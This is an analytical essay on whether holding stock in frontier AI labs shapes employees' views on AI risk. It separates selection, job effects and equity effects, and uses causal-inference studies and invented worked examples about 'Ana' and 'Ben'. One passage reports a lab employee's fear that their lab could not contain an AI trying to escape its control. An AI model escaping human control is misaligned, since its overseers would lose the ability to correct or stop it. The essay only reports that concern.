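Of these beliefs, trust in one's own lab should be the most sensitive to equity, because it is closely tied to the value of that lab's stock and it is hard to check whether the trust is warranted. An effect on estimates of extinction risk would be more surprising.

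Timing best distinguishes an equity effect from selection. If selection is the only cause, an employee held her views before she applied, and they should change only when her evidence does. If equity matters, her views should shift after she receives the grant, shift more if her stake is larger, and move with the share price. The effect should fade after she sells.

Suppose a disaster would ruin Ana's lab but she would survive it, and the evidence supports a 20% chance of it throughout. With a = 1 and c = 100 as before, her estimate would start near 20%, because her new options are not yet worth much. It would fall to about 14% on 25 November, with $6.1 million at stake, and to about 10% on 3 December, with $10.1 million at stake. If she could then sell everything, it would return to 20%. Real opinions would surely move more slowly, but over months or years the direction should be the same.

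Each prediction has an innocent explanation that researchers would need to rule out:

- **After the grant:** a new employee gets inside information and new colleagues at about the same time as her stock.
- **Larger stakes:** people who believed in the company early, or chose stock over cash, own more of it. The experiments also leave open whether a larger stake adds much, so the effect might appear when someone first owns stock and then barely grow.
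- **Share price:** a technical breakthrough can raise the price and also give employees real evidence about how fast AI is advancing. The useful price changes are those with causes unrelated to AI, such as a general fall in the stock market.
- **After a sale:** some people sell because they have already lost faith in the company. And if Ana spent years skipping the alarming reports, selling her shares won't make her remember what she never read, so a real effect could take a long time to fade.

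If an employee's trust in the lab rose after an equity grant, fell with the share price in a market-wide slump, and dropped again after a sale scheduled long before, the three changes together would be much harder to explain without equity affecting beliefs. Any one of them alone would be weak evidence of that effect.

### Equity pledged to charity

Many Anthropic employees plan to give away much of their stock, which makes it harder to say how large their stake is. One employee who has pledged half of their equity to charity argues that their own shares add very little to any bias, because donors who want to achieve something should care about the total a cause receives, not who gives it. The employee's colleagues support similar causes and together own vastly more stock, so the employee would have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned none.

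Suppose Ana has pledged $5 million of her $10 million stake, and her colleagues have pledged $1 billion to causes she supports. If she values a donated dollar a tenth as much as one she keeps, her colleagues' pledges are worth as much to her as $100 million of her own money. Her own pledge adds $0.5 million and the half she keeps adds $5 million, for an effective stake of $105.5 million. Giving up all her stock would reduce that by about 5%, to $100 million.

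The argument depends on Ana caring about what donations achieve rather than who makes them. Many people get more satisfaction from their own giving than from other people's. If she values her colleagues' donations at a hundredth of a cent per dollar, they matter to her as much as $0.1 million. Her effective stake is then $5.6 million, and giving up her stock would remove 98% of it.

Even if the argument is right, it suggests only that the employee would still be biased if they owned no shares. The employee also says they don't notice money affecting them when they argue internally for things that would cost Anthropic revenue. Others replied that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt the claim.

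So the number of shares someone owns can be a bad measure of their stake. If Ana cares about her colleagues' donations, comparing her with a coworker who owns no stock but supports the same causes would show almost no difference in their views, even if money strongly influenced both of them. Selling her shares would not remove the influence either. A researcher at a charity that expects to receive Anthropic money also has a stake in the company, and so would Ben if such a charity paid for his research.

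Researchers surveying employees would therefore need to ask them how much stock they intend to keep, how much they have pledged and to which causes, and how much they would mind if their colleagues had less to give. The answers could matter most for the very rich, who may still strongly want more money to give away long after their desire for more money for themselves has weakened.

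## Why comparing lab staff with outsiders cannot settle it

Suppose every frontier lab employee and every comparable outside researcher answered the same survey honestly, and 40% of lab staff but only 30% of outsiders wanted AI development to go faster. No real survey comes close to this, but even this one wouldn't show whether equity had changed anyone's mind. We would know what lab employees think while holding equity, but we would still have to guess what the same people would think in an outside job, or in their current jobs without the equity.

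### Splitting the gap into three parts

The split needs four percentages:

- S is the share of lab staff who favour faster development now, with their stock.
- C is the share of the same staff who would favour it if the lab had paid them cash of equal value instead.
- N is the share of the same staff who would favour it if they had never worked at a lab.
- R is the share of outside researchers who favour it.

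The observed gap is S − R, and we can write it as a sum:

S − R = (N − R) + (C − N) + (S − C)

observed gap = selection + job effect + equity effect

N and C each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the total is S − R whatever their values. A survey measures only S and R. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because nobody can report the opinions they would have had if their lives had gone differently.

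As before, an employee who stays only for her unvested stock counts under selection.

Cunningham's textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* uses ten invented cancer patients to show how a simple comparison can mislead. A perfect doctor gives each patient whichever treatment will let them live longer, surgery or chemotherapy. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years to the lives of the five people who have it. Yet the surgery patients live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so surgery seems to shorten life by 0.4 years. This happens because the surgery patients were in worse shape to begin with, and would have lived an average of 4.8 years less than the other group if everyone had received chemotherapy. Subtracting that difference from the benefit of surgery gives the misleading result (4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4).

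Cunningham can do this sum only because he made up both outcomes for every patient. With real patients, doctors see one outcome each.

In the example, surgery would have shortened the chemotherapy patients' lives by 3.2 years on average, so its effect on the people who had it was a bad guide to its effect on everyone else. The equity effect in the formula is likewise the effect on people who took lab jobs. Even if we knew it exactly, we could not assume that a grant of stock would change Ben's views by the same amount.

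### Four histories with the same gap

Each row of this table describes a different way the same gap could arise, with 40% of lab staff and 30% of outsiders favouring faster development. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| History | Never joined (N) | Lab job, cash pay (C) | Lab job, stock (S) | Selection | Job effect | Equity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts join | 40% | 40% | 40% | +10 | 0 | 0 |
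| Stock persuades | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| The job persuades | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Stock persuades worried recruits | 25% | 25% | 40% | −5 | 0 | +15 |

In the last history, the lab attracts people who are more cautious than outsiders, perhaps because they want to work on safety. Of every 100 staff, only 25 would have favoured faster development if they had never joined. Holding stock raises that number to 40. The equity effect is therefore 15 points, 1.5 times the gap in the survey, so attributing the entire gap to equity would still underestimate its effect.

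The histories have very different implications for a lab considering paying in cash. If it had paid the same people in cash from the start, 40% of them would favour faster development in the histories where enthusiasts join or the job persuades staff. Where stock persuades staff, the figure would be 30%, the same as among outsiders. In the history with worried recruits, it would be 25%, so lab staff would be more cautious than outsiders.

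Now suppose the survey finds no gap, with 30% in favour of faster development both inside and outside the labs. Recruitment, experience at work and stock might each have had no effect. But the lab might have recruited people of whom only 15% were in favour, and stock might have added 15 points. Or recruiting enthusiasts might have added 15 points (to 45%), fear of what they saw at work might have removed 20 (to 25%), and stock might have added 5 (to 30%). So the equal extinction estimates from industry and academia in AI Impacts' 2023 survey are compatible with either a large equity effect or none.

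### What a lab job does to people's views

The best reason to listen to lab staff is that they have seen things other people haven't. That experience is part of the job effect, so the effect matters in its own right, even though it makes the other two harder to measure.

Suppose Ana, who works at an AI lab, and Ben, who doesn't, both think there is a 20% chance that the lab's next model is dangerous. The lab runs a test that a dangerous model would fail 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time. If the model passes, Ana should lower her estimate to about 6%. If it fails, she should raise it to 50%. Ben never hears the result and stays at 20%. In both cases, their estimates differ because Ana has more information.

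Before the test, Ana should expect a 68% chance of a pass and a 32% chance of a fail. Her two possible estimates, weighted by those chances, average 20%, which is the estimate she already holds. People therefore shouldn't expect honest evidence they haven't yet seen to reassure or alarm them on average. But hundreds of employees may see the same result, so opinion across a whole lab can move in one direction without any bias.

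Inside information may raise worry about AI risk. For a 2024 report to the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One lab employee feared that their lab could not contain an AI that tried to escape its control. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, as saying that the people who track the risks most closely often have "the greatest levels of concern". They may have learned something alarming, or they may track the risks because they were already alarmed.

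Secret information can also make people overconfident. Ana might dismiss Ben's arguments because he hasn't seen the test results, even when the results are irrelevant to his point.

Colleagues also influence people's views, but this influence is difficult to measure. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine that Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be falling down. They prove that if we haven't measured the traits that brought friends together, we can't separate influence from similarity using observational data unless we make strong assumptions. Adding each person's earlier behaviour to the analysis does not solve this.

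Similarly, the members of a lab team may all fear the next model because one of them convinced the rest, because they were already afraid when they joined, or because they all watched the same test go wrong. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that people with social ties tend to share surroundings as well as traits, and that researchers can rarely collect enough data to account for all the traits. The people Field and colleagues interviewed generally said that their coworkers held similar views to their own, which any of these explanations would predict.

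Conversation could even create a correlation between equity and opinion when equity has no effect on opinion. Shalizi and Thomas show that when people mix with others like themselves and copy their choices, a trait can predict those choices without causing them. Suppose the people who joined a lab in 2022 own the most stock and mostly eat lunch with each other. If one of them makes a persuasive case for faster development, the idea will spread first among the employees with the most stock. A survey would then show that employees with more stock favor faster development, even if owning stock had not influenced anyone's views.

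Loyalty should mainly affect how far people trust their own lab. It might not be very strong among star researchers. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month, and several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after arriving. But the news covers famous people who move, not ordinary engineers who stay because they like their team. Loyalty to a safety team could also make someone more worried about the rest of the company.

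Finally, people want to feel that they chose the right career. In the comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the OpenAI employee leogao writes that colleagues "absolutely do" justify their work by saying that somebody else would do it otherwise. They may be right, and employees paid entirely in cash would find the thought just as comforting as those who hold equity.

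Outsiders have careers to justify too. If Ben turned down a lab's offer of several million dollars, he would find it painful to conclude that the labs were careful and that he could have done more good there. Universities also put pressure on opinions, because academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk being taken for crackpots, as one told Field and colleagues.

N is what lab staff would think if they worked elsewhere, and an outside job would influence their views too. Suppose 40% of people would favour faster development based on their evidence alone, but working at a university lowers that to 30%. Lab staff who avoided that influence would show a job effect of +10 points, even though working at the lab had not changed their views.

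### What people say and who replies

The formula is about what people believe, but surveys and journalists can record only what people say. If lab staff and outsiders differ in how honestly they report their views, that difference can create an apparent gap in their beliefs or hide a real one.

Lab staff may understate their fears to protect their jobs. They may also stay quiet for a less selfish reason. Harris told Perrigo that many of the people who confided in Gladstone thought they would lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke out publicly. Someone who stays quiet for this reason may be among the most worried people at the lab.

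Confidentiality can have a similar effect. If Ana's fear rests on a secret test, she can't tell an interviewer why she is afraid, so she may give a milder answer that she can defend in public. Ben doesn't have this problem because everything he knows about frontier models is public.

People also want to be taken seriously, and what counts as serious varies from place to place. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" is a low-status label in Silicon Valley. If so, employees there might play down their worries. But at a lab whose managers encourage talk of self-improving AI and its dangers, ambitious employees could have a reason to sound more worried than they are.

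A promise of anonymity helps only if staff believe it, and the questions researchers most need to ask are also the ones that make it easiest for an employer to work out who said what. To explain the gap between staff and outsiders, a survey would need to ask about job, hiring date and stock. At a lab of 1,000 people with 10 departments, 5 hiring years and 4 bands of stock, there are 200 possible combinations of answers, with an average of five people in each.

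Even if everyone who replies is honest, uneven reply rates can make groups that agree appear to differ, as we saw with the surveys of AI researchers. If 30% of a lab's staff favour faster development, reply rates of 14% among them and 9% among their colleagues are enough to raise the survey's figure to 40%.

Reports that rely on worried volunteers have the opposite problem. Harris called his project a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of frontier researchers. Staff without concerns had less reason to contact it, so the interviews show that some lab employees were alarmed in 2024 but not how many.

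### Controlling for age and field

Comparing only lab staff and outsiders of the same age, in the same field and with similar publications may not solve this problem. Ana and Ben already match on most of these traits, and that didn't help us explain why they disagree.

People of the same age and field can have different opinions before they choose an employer. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, all aged 32 and working on language models, and 310 of them favour faster development. Labs hire 40 of those 310 and 60 of the other 690. Then 40% of the lab staff favour faster development, compared with 30% of the 900 researchers who weren't hired (270 people). This 10-point gap is entirely due to selection, even though the two groups match exactly on age and field.

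Matching lab staff with outsiders on more traits may not be enough. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched people on 46 characteristics to examine how an online service spread among friends. They praise its data but point out that the matching could still miss whatever had not been recorded. For lab staff, the most important missing information is what they thought about AI before they applied.

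Controlling for some traits makes the comparison worse. Suppose Ana moved into safety research because of what she saw at the lab. If we compare her only with outside safety researchers, we remove some of the job effect we are trying to measure. The same problem arises if we control for seniority or for how much someone has thought about AI risk, since a lab job can change both.

### Comparing long-serving staff with new staff

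Another idea is to compare long-serving employees with new ones instead of with outsiders. Long-serving employees usually own more stock, so the difference between the two groups' views may show how owning stock affects what they think.

But newcomers also joined a company that had changed. Leogao writes that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year they have worked there. At that rate, at most half of the staff have been there for more than a year, and at most an eighth for more than three. Leogao adds that recruits from Google and Amazon have formed "little googletowns and amazontowns" that keep the culture of their old employers. If long-serving staff have more faith in OpenAI's mission than newcomers do, the reason may be that only believers were interested in the company when it was small.

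A single survey can't separate the effect of hiring year from that of time at the lab. Anyone who answered in 2026 and had been there for three years must have joined in 2023, so we can't compare people who joined in the same year but had been there for different lengths of time, or vice versa.

Long-serving staff may also look calmer than new recruits simply because more of the worried people have left. The size of this effect would depend on how many people leave each company. *#2 AI Labs*, a repost of an analysis of the AI job market, reports that 80% of recruits were still at Anthropic after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It isn't a strong source, but its figures are good enough for an illustration. If 40% of recruits were very worried about AI, and worried people were twice as likely to leave as the others, the worried share of those who stayed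 for two years would be about 32% at OpenAI's retention rate and 36% at Anthropic's.

A larger stake is also not simply a reward for long service. Fortune (2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist. If these researchers were unusually worried about safety, as the start-up's name suggests they might have been, OpenAI offered some of its largest stakes to worried people. A survey might then find that the employees with the most equity were no less worried than anyone else, even if holding it had made them much less worried than before.

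### Comparing Google with the start-ups

Google DeepMind's researchers do similar work to those at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they own stock in a company that also earns a lot from search advertising. If AI development slowed down, a Google researcher would probably lose a smaller share of her wealth than an OpenAI researcher would. So we might learn how equity affects views on AI risk by comparing the views of these researchers.

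Researchers choose employers partly for their culture. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to do much the same job, Fortune (2024) took it as a sign that a company's commitment to safety was becoming more important in the competition for staff. Others move for the stock. Axios reported that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible IPO, and they presumably expected the companies to do well. Either motive would make the start-ups' staff different from Google's before they received any shares.

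Companies also differ in how easily people can leave. Google DeepMind made some of its researchers wait six to twelve months, on full pay, before they could join a rival, according to a 2025 Fortune article. A worried researcher might stay in her job longer under those terms than she would elsewhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay in similar ways, but their leaders took opposite sides on AI and unemployment in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Sam Altman said he had been wrong to predict the loss of whole categories of jobs. These executives' public statements may not reflect what staff at either company think. But if the two companies' employees disagree in the same way, the reason is unlikely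 to be that one group owns stock and the other doesn't.

There are also too few companies to separate the effect of equity from that of company culture. Suppose equity has no effect, and differences in culture rank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta randomly by how worried their staff are. OpenAI and Anthropic would be the two least worried one time in six, since there are six possible pairs. That result would look like clear evidence that start-up equity makes people complacent. Surveying 10,000 employees at each company wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same four cultures more precisely.

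### How far bounds can help

We can't measure selection directly, but we can ask how large it would have to be to change our conclusion. With 40% of lab staff in favour of faster development and no further assumptions, the share of those same staff who would have favoured it had they worked elsewhere could be anything from 0% to 100%. The job and equity together could therefore have changed their support by anything from −60 to +40 percentage points, so we can't tell even whether they raised or lowered it.

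Assuming a limit on the effect of selection narrows the range. If selection accounts for no more than 5 points in either direction, the job and equity together added between 5 and 15 points. If selection could account for up to 10 points, they added between 0 and 20, and we can't be sure that they had any effect. So anyone who claims that working at a lab makes people favour speed has to argue that selection contributes less than 10 points.

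Statisticians have more general versions of the same idea. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes two of them, the robustness value and the E-value, which both measure how strong a hidden trait would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that after we account for age and field, the size of people's stakes explains 2% of the remaining variation in their views. The robustness value asks how much of the remaining variation in both stakes and views a hidden trait would have to explain to wipe out this result:

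robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f² = 0.02 ÷ 0.98

An unmeasured trait could explain the result without any equity effect if it accounted for about 13% of the variance in both how much stock people own and what they think now, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.36 with each. Early confidence in AI could easily be that closely related to both.

*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes the warning in the literature that there is no inherent reason for measured traits to reveal the bias from unmeasured ones. Suppose controlling for age and field reduces the gap between lab staff and outsiders from 10 points to 8. Unmeasured traits would have to matter four times as much as age and field to explain what is left. For lab staff, this is particularly weak evidence against such traits, because an unmeasured trait like someone's earlier opinion of AI probably predicts their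 current opinion far better than their age does.

The conclusion can also depend heavily on technical choices. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) includes an example about attitudes to cutting spending on the poor. Hidden traits only about 3% as important as the measured ones were enough to overturn that result. When the researchers also limited how strongly hidden traits could affect people's answers, the threshold rose to 54%. A reader who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge how secure the finding was.

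*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) shows that, under a popular method of correcting for hidden traits, the trait needed to reverse an estimated effect can be much weaker than the one needed to reduce it to zero. This happens because the corrected estimate can jump from positive to negative, or the reverse, without passing through zero. An analyst might therefore report that only very strong selection could explain away the finding that equity makes people favour speed, when modest selection would be consistent with equity making them more cautious.

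Comparing lab staff with outsiders requires a judgement about how much bias hidden traits cause, however much data is available. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the data alone can't refute even the extreme assumption that they cause none. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says that using sensitivity measures usually means deciding directly how large a bias is plausible. Someone who already suspects that stock corrupts people's judgement will probably choose a smaller figure for the bias from selection than someone who works at a lab.

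These limits on selection still don't separate the effect of the job from the effect of equity. Separating them requires another assumption, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) develops a separate check for hidden traits at this kind of step. If the job and equity together added between 5 and 15 points, and the job alone could have moved opinion by up to 10 points either way, the equity effect is between −5 and +25 points. To narrow that range, researchers need to find people whose equity stakes changed for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about AI while their jobs stayed the same.

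## Studies elsewhere that separated selection from influence

Researchers in other fields have sometimes managed to separate selection from influence, either by following the same people through a change in pay or by using cases where a lottery or legal accident determined who received an asset. In most of these studies, a new stake or role changed what people did or believed, but the best-measured change in opinion was modest. Selection had a large effect on some outcomes and almost none on others.

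### When a company changes how it pays

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States, switched from paying its installers by the hour to paying them for each piece of glass they fitted, about $20 on average, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used the company's records on 3,707 installers over 19 months to measure how their output changed.

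Output could rise because the same installers worked faster, or because slow installers left and fast ones joined. Lazear first compared output under the new pay with output under the old, adjusting for the time of year and other changes over time, and found that it was 36% higher under the new pay. Most installers had worked under both systems, so he could then compare each installer's output under one with the same installer's output under the other. This gave a gain of 20%. A little over half of the total gain therefore came from the same people working faster, and the rest came from differences in who was working under each system.

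Lazear (2000), the published article, gives the total gain as 44%. The two versions nearly agree, because Lazear measured output on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate of 0.36 strictly means a rise of 43% and 0.20 means 22%. MIT Sloan's teaching notes, *Safelight Autoglass*, round the total to 40% and divide it evenly.

The company's change in pay affected output mainly through influence, but it reduced sick leave almost entirely through selection. Paid sick time fell by almost 60%, yet individual installers took about as much of it as before. People who often called in sick left, and people who rarely did so replaced them.

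So we shouldn't expect the same split between selection and equity's influence for all four risk views. Equity might attract people who already expect fast progress without changing that expectation, but still change how much they trust their employer.

Lazear's method would be harder to use at a lab. Safelite phased in the new pay without a lottery, starting in lower-wage areas and soon after new managers had taken over, so something else in a branch could have helped its installers improve. But fitting a windscreen is much the same job from one year to the next, while the evidence about AI keeps changing, so a lab employee's views could change a lot in 19 months whatever her pay. Researchers would need to compare her with colleagues whose pay had not changed yet.

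The 20% figure doesn't carry over either, because installers earned more for every extra windscreen, while employees earn nothing directly for holding a reassuring belief about AI. Even in factories, the link between work and pay is often looser than it was at Safelite. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* attributes the decline of piece rates there to modern production, in which the same workers do some tasks that are easy to observe and others that are hard.

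### Two lotteries instead of one

The cleanest template is a study of a South African company that made small loans at about 200% interest a year. Lenders often suspect that borrowers who pay higher rates default more, either because high rates attract riskier people or because they give the same people less reason to repay. A single interest rate combines the two effects, so Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the rate that attracted people from the rate they paid.

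1. In 2003 the lender posted offers to 57,533 former clients, each at a randomly chosen interest rate. Clients who applied knew only this rate. There were 5,028 applicants, and 4,348 of them got loans.
2. Once a loan officer had approved the loan, a computer revealed the actual rate. For 41% of clients it was lower than the offer, again at random. For the others it was the same.
3. When the paperwork was complete, a random 47% learned that they could keep their rate on future loans for a year if they repaid on time.

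When two groups of borrowers both end up paying 8% a month, but one answered an offer of 11% and the other an offer of 8%, their final terms are identical. If the first group defaults more, the higher offer must have attracted different people, which is selection. When two groups both answered an offer of 11%, but one got a surprise cut to 8%, the same offer attracted both, so any difference in how they repay must come from the terms.

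This works only if the hidden rates really are a surprise. Karlan and Zinman checked that the rates were unrelated to clients' decisions to apply and loan officers' decisions to approve them, and every approved client took the loan.

The promise of cheaper future loans cut default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure of default. A lower rate on the current loan had a weaker and less certain effect. The selection effect was in the expected direction on every measure but was never statistically significant.

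The estimates are too imprecise to conclude that selection hardly mattered. Each extra percentage point on the monthly rate in the letter was associated with an increase of about 0.7 points in the share of borrowers in serious arrears, with a standard error of 0.5. Raising the offered rate by 3.5 points a month, the average discount in the experiment, would therefore add about 2.5 points to that share, as much as the promise of cheaper future loans removed. The true effect of a 3.5-point increase could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 6 points.

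Karlan and Zinman's borrowers were former clients with good records, so the lender had already screened out many of the riskiest people. A study of long-serving lab staff would have the same weakness. Two kinds of selection can also cancel out. Stock might attract some people who trust a lab and others who distrust it but fear being left behind by AI, leaving the average level of trust unchanged.

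Suppose a lab used this design. It advertises identical jobs, and a lottery decides whether each reader sees a package with stock or one with cash of equal value. After people accept, a second lottery decides which package they get. The lab gives everyone a bonus so that nobody feels cheated (in the South African study, any surprise change improved the borrower's terms). A year later, an outside organisation asks the employees whether they trust the lab to handle AI responsibly. The percentages are invented.

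| Package advertised | Package received | Trust the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Cash | 45% |
| Stock | Cash | 52% |
| Stock | Stock | 60% |

Simply comparing people paid in stock with people paid in cash would show a gap of 15 points. The first two rows differ only in whom the advertisement attracted, which accounts for 7 points. The last two rows differ only in what people received, so the equity effect is 8 points. The job itself doesn't affect either difference because everyone does the same work.

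The 7 points include only selection by the form of pay. Everybody in the table was willing to work at a frontier lab, so we can't learn from the experiment how they differ from Ben, who never applied. Adding a fourth group, who applied for cash pay but received stock, would show whether stock also affects people who weren't looking for it.

### When people get assets by chance

The windscreen and loan repayment studies measured behaviour. The closest experiment on opinions is *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019). About six weeks before the Israeli election of March 2015, Jha and Shayo randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters into two groups. They gave the 309 people in the control group nothing and offered the other 1,036 financial assets worth $50 or $100. The larger amount was a little more than an average day's wage. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares. Participants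 could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week, and lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision.

Of the people who received the offer, 30.9% voted for left-wing parties, compared with 24.8% of the control group. In Israel, the left mainly means parties that favour restarting peace talks. Right-wing parties got 31.2% of the vote in the offer group and 35.8% in the control group. The difference on the left would rarely arise by chance, but the one on the right is less certain. The two groups had voted almost identically in 2013.

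Participants probably weren't trying to please the researchers, because the researchers asked about politics in separate surveys that seemed unrelated to the investment study. At the end, they asked participants what the study could teach, and only one mentioned the elections.

Even without the experiment's assets, people in the same data who had recently traded shares were 9 or 10 points more likely to vote left than people who had not. That gap is larger than the 6 points the experiment produced, and an ordinary survey could not have shown how much of it came from owning shares.

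Self-interest doesn't explain the result well. Jha and Shayo made a third of the asset group sell everything just before election day, which left them with no financial stake in the outcome. The effect on their votes was at least as strong as on those who kept their assets. Assets worth $50 had almost as large an effect as assets worth $100, and the effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year.

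Jha and Shayo think the assets made people pay more attention to the economic costs of conflict. People with assets read more financial news and knew more about how the market had done. They also seemed about 4 percentage points more likely to call the economy the country's main issue, though that estimate is imprecise. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

If lab stock works the same way, checking whether an employee's views change after she sells is a less reliable test for an equity effect. She will still know what she learned from years of following the company's prospects, so her views might not move back even if the stock had changed them.

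In Israel, where conflict is bad for share prices, people with shares became more willing to make concessions to end it. Owning shares therefore doesn't necessarily make people complacent. A lab employee with stock might become more alert to the kind of accident that would ruin her company, while still giving too little thought to risks that don't affect its share price.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Jha and Shayo included extra centrist voters, who change parties more easily. When they corrected for this, the gain for the left shrank from about 6 points to 4.3, although the loss for the right grew slightly to 5.1. The treatment also combined ownership with price updates and a weekly trading decision. An employee with unvested options gets plenty of news about her company's value but can't trade them, and the experiment doesn't show what ownership does without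 trading.

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo gave people in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. According to their summary, the sample was 2,700 adults, 60% of whom had never invested in the stock market. Investing in shares moved participants' views on merit and personal responsibility to the right. An early version of the paper, Margalit and Shayo (2017), also reported more support for privatising national insurance and for letting people invest their own savings in the stock market.

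The two experiments found a shift to the left in Israel and to the right in England, but they conflict less than this suggests, because the main divide in Israeli politics is over the peace process. On economic policy, Jha and Shayo's Israeli participants moved slightly to the right, if at all. The clearest shift was towards thinking that poor people, rather than the government, should be responsible for their own welfare. Owning shares seems to change particular opinions with some connection to markets, and whether the result counts as left or right depends on the country.

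A group of squatters on the outskirts of Buenos Aires had a much larger stake than a day's wage in shares. They had occupied a piece of land, and the Argentine Congress passed a law to buy it from its owners and give it to them. Some owners accepted the compensation and others contested it in court for years, according to Galiani and Schargrodsky (2005). As a result, some families became legal owners while their neighbours did not, for reasons unrelated to the families.

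Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky compared the two groups' opinions in *The Formation of Beliefs*. Squatters with land titles held beliefs more favourable to a free market. For example, they were more likely to think that money is important for happiness. They had held a valuable asset for years, which makes their position more like a lab employee's than that of participants in a six-week trading game.

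But Galiani and Schargrodsky found that families with land titles also invested more in their houses, had smaller households and gave their children a better education, although they earned no more from work. These changes, rather than ownership itself, may have shifted their opinions. A large stake in a lab could change an employee's life in similar ways, but so could the same amount of cash.

These results are hard to apply to the equity effect because neither study compared people who received an asset with people who received cash instead. The squatters got a land title or nothing, and Jha and Shayo's control group got no assets. Jha and Shayo looked for signs that simply being given something valuable had changed people's votes and found none, but $100 is too little to show how sudden wealth affects people.

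### Beliefs that come with a role

Some lab employees make the company's case to recruits, customers, journalists or officials. Doing this could change their views on AI risk even if they owned no stock.

Debating competitions are a good test of influence because the organisers randomly assign each debater a side of the motion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) asked debaters about relevant facts and rewarded accurate answers. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards those that favoured their assigned side, and they became more confident in that side's position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. They also persisted when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger, which fits the wishful-thinking experiments described earlier.

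A preliminary version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also reported a change in attitudes, with debaters more willing to donate to causes that matched their side. The final article's abstract mentions only factual beliefs and confidence, so the effect on attitudes may be less well established.

These were experienced debaters, who know better than most people that they could have been assigned the other side. If they still persuade themselves, a researcher who regularly explains why her lab can be trusted probably does too. This is an effect of the job, but a survey could easily mistake it for an effect of equity. Senior staff tend to speak for the company more often and may also own more stock, so employees with more stock would trust the lab more even if the stock had no influence. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask employees how often they defend the company as well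 as how much of its stock they own.

### Private money as a test of sincerity

All of these studies depend on what people say or do in front of researchers, employers or lenders. An employee who publicly plays down the danger might believe what she says, or she might be protecting the share price. One way to find out is to look at what she does with her own money when she thinks nobody is watching.

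After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected that bankers had known the housing market was heading for a crash and had kept selling mortgage investments for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this on midlevel managers in securitisation, the business of turning loans such as mortgages into tradable investments. They looked at the homes these managers bought and sold for themselves between 2004 and 2006. A manager who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least put off buying, whatever she told her clients.

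On average, the managers neither timed the market nor showed caution. Cheng and colleagues noted in an earlier summary that some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. A preliminary version of their paper compared the managers with lawyers who specialised in real estate, who did better with their own homes. The managers apparently believed in the market they were selling, and working inside it had not given them better judgement about it than informed outsiders had.

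A manager who didn't sell a house may have expected a crash but stayed because moving is expensive and the children liked their school. It is therefore essential to compare managers with other groups, such as lawyers, who also have children and moving costs.

The managers' home purchases show that they were mostly sincere, but not whether their beliefs came from selection, pay or the job itself. Securitisation may have attracted people who were already confident about housing. Their bonuses may have made it easier to be confident, or they may have picked up their confidence from colleagues and the models they used at work.

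For a lab employee, the obvious equivalent is what she does with her stock once she can sell it. An employee who keeps almost all of a $10 million stake when she is free to sell probably believes in the company. We learn much less if she sells most of it, because someone with nearly all her wealth in one company has good reason to sell even when she expects it to do well.

We can't tell from either choice what Ana thinks about extinction, which would make the cash as worthless as the shares. Her pension wouldn't settle the question either. She would have little reason to lock up money until she is 65 if she expected the world to end within ten years, or if she expected AI to make everyone rich. From a low pension contribution, we could infer that she expects the world to change enormously, but not whether she is looking forward to it.

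### How much carries over to a lab

The table gives the results that researchers could divide or measure most clearly.

| Study | Outcome | Due to selection | Due to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear | Windscreens fitted | About half of the gain | About half: roughly 20% more from the same workers |
| Lazear | Paid sick leave | Nearly all of the fall | Almost none |
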